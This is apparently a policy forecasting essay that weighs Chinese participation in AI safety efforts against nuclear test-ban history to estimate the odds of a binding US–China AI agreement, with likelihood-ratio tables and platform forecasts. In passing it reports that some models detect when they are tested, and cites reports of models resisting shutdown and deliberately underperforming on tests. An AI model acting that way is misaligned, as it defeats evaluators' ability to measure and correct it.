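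Biological weapons resemble AI in some important ways. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may own the same equipment, just as one AI model can help both a network's defenders and its attackers. A nuclear explosion is much easier to recognise than a harmful use of either technology. Inspectors in both fields would also have to enter private companies that have secrets to protect.

In 1994 American nuclear weapons laboratories began technical exchanges with their Chinese counterparts on subjects such as arms control and the protection of nuclear material. The programme was narrower and had less money than a similar one with Russia. In Beijing in 1998, the two sides demonstrated equipment for safeguarding nuclear material. The next year a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied, and the exchanges stopped.

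The exchanges were not meant to produce a treaty, so it is a little unfair to call them a failed attempt at one. China did sign the comprehensive test ban two years after they began, but that is weak evidence that they succeeded. They are still relevant because they are the only case here in which the same two countries worked together on sensitive technology. Politicians ended the work because of suspicions that the scientists could not dispel. Cooperation on AI testing would face the same danger, since the evaluators would be handling commercially and militarily valuable information.

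### China's own record

China stayed out of the first round of test-ban diplomacy because it was preparing for its first nuclear test, which it carried out in October 1964. It did not attend the 1958 conference and never signed the 1963 treaty.

By the 1990s China was taking part in the talks on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests and in the technical work that supported them, but it also kept testing. Its last explosion was on 29 July 1996, and it signed the treaty less than two months later, on the day it opened for signature. Chinese negotiators had apparently been willing to discuss a ban for years but were in no hurry to be bound by one until their weapons scientists had finished. China's part in the talks was therefore not a sign of restraint from 1994 to 1996, except at the end of that period, when it stopped testing and signed.

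China has not ratified the treaty in the thirty years since. Neither has the United States, and Beijing has little reason to go first. China did agree to host monitoring stations, but the first of them received its certificate only in late 2016. Norway's first station received its certificate in 2000, and all six of its stations had certificates by 2013. A country can therefore join a technical system and still be slow to do what it agreed to, so its pace is more informative than its membership.

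China's entry into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, shows that financial help can speed up a country's decision to join a treaty. China stayed out at first. Its leaders objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and that substitutes for the chemicals would be expensive. In June 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with more money to come if China and India joined. China joined a year later.

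Scientists had established the damage to the ozone layer before 1990, so the money was the new element that year. An equivalent offer on AI would probably have to include advanced chips, which Chinese developers find hardest to get. The US government regards its control over chips as its main source of pressure and has shown no sign of offering them in return for safety rules. China is also far richer than it was in 1990, so a modest fund would be less likely to persuade it.

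### How far the cases support a forecast

Of the five joint efforts, two preceded a treaty that came into force, one produced a treaty that has not yet come into force, and two produced no treaty. The success rate is 40% if only treaties in force count, and 60% if the pending treaty counts too. Neither figure should be used in a forecast about AI without adjustment.

The true strict rate is almost certainly well below the 40% (2 in 5) found in these cases, partly because people remember the conference before the 1963 treaty better than the working groups whose reports nobody acted on. If there were also ten forgotten cases that led to nothing, the rate would be 2 in 15, or 13%. With twenty, it would be 2 in 25, or 8%. There is no complete list of such groups, so the exact rate is a matter of judgement.

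The two successes are also closely related, since they involve the same two governments, the same weapon and some of the same people. Romney, whose estimates discouraged Congress in 1959, was the leading American expert on detection in Moscow in 1974. It may be more accurate to treat the two successes as part of a single long negotiation that produced results when relations were good.

Another objection is that governments often wanted an agreement before the joint technical work began, which helps to explain why they did the work. In 1988 the governments arranged the experiment because they already wanted to ratify the treaty. In 1958 the Soviets arrived wanting a halt to testing, and spent the first two days trying to get the West to agree to one in advance. The United States was less committed, but its secretary of state had already said that the monitoring would not need to be technically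 perfect, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

If governments usually begin joint measurement only when they already want an agreement, arranging more technical meetings may do little to make them want a treaty. Forecasters could still use joint measurement as a sign that governments want an agreement, whether or not it helps them reach one. It is much weaker evidence when scientists cooperate for the sake of the science or a government joins for prestige. The Group of Scientific Experts, for example, worked through years in which Washington did not want a complete ban.

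AI tests also measure something less clearly defined than seismic signals do. A kiloton is a definite amount of energy, yet the estimates were still badly wrong. In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which the Americans believed corresponded to about 20 kilotons. They later learned that it corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the Soviet site, because the rock was different. A treaty with that threshold would have limited Soviet tests to a quarter of the yield allowed for American ones, and neither side would have known this when it signed.

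There is no standard unit for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as the kiloton is for the force of an explosion. Scores on particular tasks depend on the tools and number of attempts the model is given, and developers replace models every few months. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which could distort the results. The Soviets could have tried to muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in an underground cavity, but an American project to build such a cavity for a small test had spent more than $3 million by 1965 without starting construction.

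AI evaluators have an easier job than the experts of 1958 in one respect, because two countries can run the same test on identical copies of an open-weight model as often as they like and see exactly where their results differ. The 1958 experts had only one underground explosion to study, and they couldn't repeat it. Technical work on AI could therefore move faster than seismology did, at least for models that both sides can obtain. But faster technical work would shorten only the delay due to science, and much of the delay in the nuclear cases was due to politics.

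If Chinese and American institutes began a joint test in 2027 and a treaty took five years to come into force, as it did after 1958, it would do so in 2032, too late for a forecast that ends in 2030. A two-year wait, like the one after the 1988 experiment, would meet that deadline, but the governments had signed that treaty fourteen years before the experiment.

The lags in this table run from the start of the joint work.

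| Joint technical work | Outcome | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Partial test ban in force, 1963; underground tests still allowed | 5 years |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | Comprehensive test ban adopted, 1996; not in force | 20 years to a text, 50 years and counting to a binding treaty |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Threshold treaty, signed in 1974, in force in 1990 | 2 years |
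| VEREX, 1992–93 | Negotiations on a protocol collapsed, 2001 | No protocol |
| US–China laboratory exchanges, from 1994 | Ended amid espionage charges, 1999 | No treaty |

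## How far each degree of engagement should move a forecast

Together, the signatures, the panel seats and CnAISDA justify raising a 4% forecast of a binding agreement to about 5%. A joint test by Chinese and American institutes would justify about 17%. Most of the difference arises because, if no agreement were coming, Chinese professors would probably still sign statements, but the two governments would rarely arrange a joint test.

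The ranges in this table are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can put a different number into Bayes' rule.

| Degree of engagement | Likelihood ratio | A 4% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists sign statements or join unofficial dialogues | 1.0–1.2 | 4.0–4.8% |
| Scientists serve as government nominees | 1.0–1.2 | 4.0–4.8% |
| A state-backed body deals with foreign institutes | 1.1–1.4 | 4.4–5.5% |
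| The government holds talks on testing or joins the network | 1.3–3.5 | 5–13% |
| Institutes of both countries run a joint test | 2–6 | 8–20% |
| Foreign testers get access to models before release | 5–20 | 17–45% |

### Reasons for the ranges

The range for statements and unofficial dialogues starts at 1.0 because they are common. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, an article by Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. Such dialogues sometimes lead to official ones. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits a dialogue begun in 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University with helping to prepare the Geneva talks of May 2024. But those talks came five years after the dialogue began, and they produced no rules.

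A government nomination should move a forecast by the same range as a private signature. China's nomination of Zeng Yi to the *International AI Safety Report*'s panel is slightly more official than a private signature, but the panel has no power, and 28 other countries also nominated someone.

CnAISDA's participation should move a forecast slightly more because Beijing lets it speak for China. The difference should be small, because a government preparing to accept a duty to test models would probably have decided by now who should do the testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight other Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject, from the Cyberspace Administration to the army, and concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It finds a similar gap in Washington, where the classified evaluation process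 begun by a June 2026 executive order is still voluntary.

Government talks vary a great deal. Kimmel notes that both sides may want to talk without acting, for instance to look responsible or to add an item to a thin summit document. If talks like those of 2026 would happen in 90% of the futures that lead to an agreement and 70% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the talks multiply the odds of an agreement by that much. The top of the range applies to China joining the testing network as a full member.

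Joint tests have some historical precedent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the American and Soviet nuclear explosions of 1988 as a case where joint measurement "facilitated progress on arms control agreements", though both governments had already signed the treaty in question. The earlier cases as a whole, with an allowance for forgotten failures, suggest that roughly 8–13% of such efforts precede a treaty in force. Moving a forecast from 4% to that range takes a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 to 4, so a ratio of 5 is somewhat generous. A ratio of 5 would suit a test in which both institutes handed over full logs and published results that embarrassed their own companies. A token test of an old open model would justify a ratio nearer 2.

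Access before release has the highest ratios but the least evidence to support them, because China and the United States have never given each other such access. American developers do open unreleased models to the American institute without a treaty, so access can exist without one at least within a single country. A Chinese company might also, with Beijing's consent, invite British testers in purely to win foreign customers. The bottom of the range is for a case like that, and the top is for China and the United States giving each other access, which is hard to imagine unless they were already close to an agreement.

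### One circle of people, counted three times

The easiest mistake is to multiply the ratios for signals that come from the same people. Suppose a forecaster gives a ratio of 1.2 each to the Chinese role in the *International AI Safety Report*, the joint statements and CnAISDA. If the three were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73, and the forecast would rise from 4% to 6.7%. If they are one signal, the ratio is 1.2 and the forecast rises to only 4.8%.

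The names suggest that they are close to one signal.

| Person | *International AI Safety Report* | IDAIS | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser, 2026 edition | Co-convened the first meeting; signed in Shanghai and London | Among its leaders; heads a member institute |
| Zeng Yi | China's nominee to the expert panel | Signed the first three statements | Among its leaders |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser, 2026 edition | Co-convened the first meeting; signed in London | Works at a member university |
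| Xue Lan | No known role | Signed in Shanghai | Chaired its launch; among its leaders |
| Fu Ying | No known role | Signed in Shanghai | Its best-known advocate |
| Wei Kai and Hu Naying | No known role | Signed in Shanghai | Work at a member think tank, CAICT |

If Yao had decided in 2023 not to spend time on AI risk, all three columns would look weaker. A forecaster who already knew that Yao, Zeng and Zhang were worried about AI and free to say so would have expected them to join any new panel or association.

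The overlap is only partial, because CnAISDA also needed the agreement of eight institutions and at least the government's permission. A fair compromise is to give the first signal its full 1.2 and the other two 1.05 each, which produces 5.2%. A forecaster who ends up near 6.7% has almost certainly counted Yao three times.

### Absence from the network, and what joining would change

China's absence from the testing network is weak evidence against a binding agreement. Suppose China would by now have joined in 10% of the cases where an agreement follows and in 3% of those where none does. Both numbers are low because nobody appears to have invited China. The likelihood ratio for its absence is then 0.90 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.93, which lowers the forecast from 4% to 3.7%.

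If China did join, the ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.03, about 3.3, and the forecast would rise to 12%.

The 10% and the 3% are guesses, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change.

| Chance that China has joined, if an agreement follows | Chance that it has joined, if none follows | Forecast after its absence | Forecast after it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.6% | 29% |
| 10% | 3% | 3.7% | 12% |
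| 10% | 5% | 3.8% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.7% | 8% |

The result for absence barely changes in the first three rows. It matters only in the last row, which assumes that if China were heading toward an agreement, it would have had an even chance of joining the network. Anyone who treats China's absence as a bad sign has to assume something similar, and therefore that the network was open to China.

The result for joining is much less stable, ranging from 8% to 29% depending mostly on how likely China would be to join for prestige alone. The direction of the change is reliable, but the 12% figure is only a rough estimate.

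A joint test that followed membership would need a smaller ratio than a joint test alone, because members of the network routinely run such tests. Once China was a member, a joint test might follow in 90% of the futures with an agreement and 60% of those without, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the 3.3 for membership by 1.5 would take the forecast to 17%, the same as for a joint test alone. Multiplying it by 5, the ratio for a joint test alone, would take the forecast to 41%, which is too high.

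A forecaster can apply the same method to the existing record. Starting from a 4% forecast made before any of it happened, they could multiply by 1.2 for the scientists and CnAISDA, by 1.3 for the government talks and by 0.93 for China's absence from the network, which gives about 5.6%.

### American consent, old news and substitutes for a treaty

Washington also has to accept the agreement. One way to reach 4% is to assume that China is willing in 20% of futures, that the United States is willing in 40% of those, and that the two find checks they both trust in half of the futures where both are willing. If a forecaster became certain that China was willing, and learned nothing else, the forecast would rise only to 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%. On these assumptions, evidence about China's willingness alone cannot have a ratio above 6. Access before release can have a higher ratio because it would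 also be evidence about the United States and about whether the checks work.

News about American willingness can therefore move the forecast more than most Chinese participation does. If the chance of American willingness rose from 40% to 60%, the forecast would rise from 4% to 6%, a bigger increase than participation by the scientists and CnAISDA together would justify.

A forecaster who chose 4% in December 2026, knowing about the Shanghai consensus and CnAISDA, should not raise it because of them, since the estimate already reflects them. Only new information should change the forecast. A sixth joint statement by the same professors would provide very little, and more talks like the earlier ones might not provide much either. VOA reported that McGuire told a panel the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, results that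 clearly go further would be surprising and should move a forecast more.

The hardest problem is that good technical cooperation may replace a treaty. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and they share some testing methods. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now, and treats them as "a bonus". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise describes a dialogue that "is not a negotiation at all", in which both sides regularly share evaluations and ways of reducing particular risks.

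If governments followed this advice, joint tests would be more common in futures without an agreement. A ratio of 5 could come from joint tests happening in 25% of futures with an agreement and 5% of those without. If they happened in 10% of futures without an agreement, the ratio would be 2.5 and a joint test would raise the forecast to only about 9%. The more successful Sheehan's approach is, the weaker a joint test is as evidence for a treaty. His approach might still reduce the danger more than a weak treaty would.

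### How others read the record

The most hopeful collection of evidence is a memo on promising signals from China by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The version updated on 13 October 2026 lists 13 items and corrects the month of CnAISDA's founding to February 2025. Eight items are statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats or state bodies, or texts that China endorsed. In one, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

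The best item, new in the October version, is a September 2026 statement by the national standards committee TC260 that AI shows a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems help to build better ones, and that this may go beyond human control. MIRI notes that the committee also covered reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests. Because this is domestic guidance, it is less likely than an ambassador's speech to be a performance for foreigners.

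The memo is less useful for forecasting. It gives no probabilities, and because its purpose is to compile statements that show a Chinese desire to coordinate, it leaves out contrary evidence. Zeng Yi appears in four of the 13 items and Xue Lan in two, which repeats the double-counting problem. None of the items describes China limiting a Chinese developer under an international rule or letting foreigners test an unreleased model. MIRI also writes that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017. If so, nine years have passed without an agreement despite that willingness, and a sensible forecaster would already have taken it into account.

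McGuire reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, judging China "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful limits on its ability to catch up. He led American policy on AI and China under Biden, and he doubts Beijing's good faith partly because of what he saw of the Geneva talks. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which was followed within nine months by a hotline and the partial test ban. He thinks China would make friendly statements whether or not it meant to accept limits, so a forecaster who agreed with him would give those statements a likelihood ratio of about 1.

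McGuire and MIRI disagree mainly about whether China would have made the same statements anyway. McGuire has the better argument about the statements, because China gives up little by making them. But his "extremely unlikely" is strong, and it applies to China as things stood in spring 2026. He acknowledges in his article that a wider American lead or a serious crisis could change Beijing's mind.

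Kimmel asked two small groups how likely official talks were to make meaningful progress on each of 12 topics. Seven former American officials rated only nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software above 50%. Six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work were more optimistic on nearly every topic. The respondents came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so the difference is only weak evidence. People who spend time with Yao and his colleagues may know something the former officials don't, or they may have chosen this work because they were already hopeful. Kimmel considers treaties unlikely in the near term.

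After the May summit, one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* saw "a small but genuine possibility" of a first consensus on screening synthetic DNA or on safeguards for models. This hope is narrower than MIRI's and easier to defend, because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed foreign-policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. A plurality thought a US–China agreement was the most likely route to binding global rules.

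This last finding isn't evidence of optimism, because CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked who would most likely have driven a binding framework *if* one emerged by 2035. A respondent who thought the chance was 1% could still have picked the United States and China. In their summary of the results, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call such an agreement "a dim prospect". The survey is also weak evidence of Chinese opinion, since 84% of those who gave a location were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific.

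### Forecasting platforms

Several online platforms have posted questions close to the event being forecast. The closest is Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a single number.

| Source and date | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 8 October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
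| Metaculus, 4 July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Metaculus, 14 November 2025 | 17% | 26% | 36% |

CnAISDA's launch and the Shanghai consensus both fall between the first and last of these dates, and the forecasts did not rise. Part of the fall for 2030 reflects the passing of time. If the chance per month had stayed constant from October 2024, the 20% would have shrunk to about 16% by November 2025, close to the forecasters' 17%. They seem to have given the Chinese developments almost no weight, which fits ratios near 1. But Trump's return to office in that period could have hidden a small increase. The forecasts also came from few people, apparently only 22 when a listing on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 16% for 2030 in August 2025.

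The wording of a forecasting question affects the forecast more than most of the evidence about China does. Metaculus' January 2025 question *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* was about whether the United States and China would *sign* such a treaty, and 19 forecasters gave 35% by 2030 and 59% by 2035. A country can sign a treaty and never ratify it, as both did with the comprehensive test ban, so signing should be more likely than being a party. Still, a gap of about 15 points between the question about signing and the one about being a party suggests that these forecasters had not thought very hard about either.

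In early June 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits, forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 9% chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A limit is harder to agree on than monitoring, but an "agreement" need not be a treaty, so the 9% isn't directly comparable with the 17%.

Manifold, where people bet play money, is less helpful. Its question *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* asks whether the two governments will jointly commit to a named set of safety tests by the end of 2027. It displayed 25% in April 2026, but nobody had traded, so that was only the starting value. The automated system that wrote the question estimated 7% in its explanation. The exchange of best practices that Bessent expects would not meet the question's strict terms. Another question, *Will there be an international moratorium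 on frontier AGI development*, stood at 23% for the end of 2033, with nine traders, in March 2026. The answer could be yes without China if an American-led group of countries imposed a moratorium and threatened to enforce it on everyone else.

The Metaculus forecasts are well above 4%, partly because a weak treaty that only monitored AI development could count. Someone who trusts those forecasts can start from 17% instead. The next table applies the same ratios to different starting points.

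| Starting forecast | One expert-level signal (1.2) | Absence from the network (0.93) | China joins the network (3.3) | Joint test (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3% | 5% |
| 4% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 12% | 17% |
| 10% | 12% | 9% | 27% | 36% |
| 17% | 20% | 16% | 41% | 51% |

In every row, the starting probability affects the forecast far more than the expert-level signal does. If one person puts the chance at 4% and another at 17%, Zeng Yi's seat on a panel will not settle their disagreement, but a joint test would move both forecasts substantially.

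### Events to watch

The ratios in the final table assume that a forecaster's estimate was 4% before they learned of each event. The ratios should not be multiplied together when several events follow from one decision.

Use of the incident channel gets a higher ratio than its launch, because crisis lines can fail when someone needs them. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

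| Event | Direction and rough ratio | 4% becomes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same scientists issue another IDAIS statement | None, 1.0 | 4% | IDAIS website |
| Evaluators from the American institute and CAICT attend an official AI round | Up, 1.2 | 4.8% | US Treasury and Chinese commerce ministry summaries |
| No official AI round takes place by spring 2027 | Down, 0.8 | 3.2% | The same summaries; Reuters |
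| Beijing names a regulator, such as the Cyberspace Administration, as its contact for AI incidents | Up, 1.3 | 5.1% | Chinese foreign ministry; Concordia AI's newsletter |
| One government uses the channel to report a real incident | Up, 1.5 | 5.9% | Probably press leaks before any official notice |
| The United States makes tests before release compulsory at home | Up, 1.5 | 5.9% | Congress; the Federal Register |
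| A serving Chinese vice minister signs a call for legally binding tests | Up, 2 | 8% | IDAIS website; Chinese state media |
| China turns down full membership of the testing network | Down, 0.7 | 2.8% | The British institute, as coordinator; press reports |
| Both governments commit to a named set of safety tests | Up, 3 | 11% | White House and Chinese foreign ministry statements |
| China joins the testing network as a full member | Up, 3.3 | 12% | The British institute; NIST |
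| Chinese and American institutes publish a joint test | Up, 5 | 17% | The American institute; CAICT |
| Each country's testers get access to the other's unreleased models | Up, up to 20 | Up to 45% | Developers' safety reports; the institutes |
| The two governments open negotiations on a binding text about testing or release | Up, 10 or more | 29% or more | A joint statement by the leaders |
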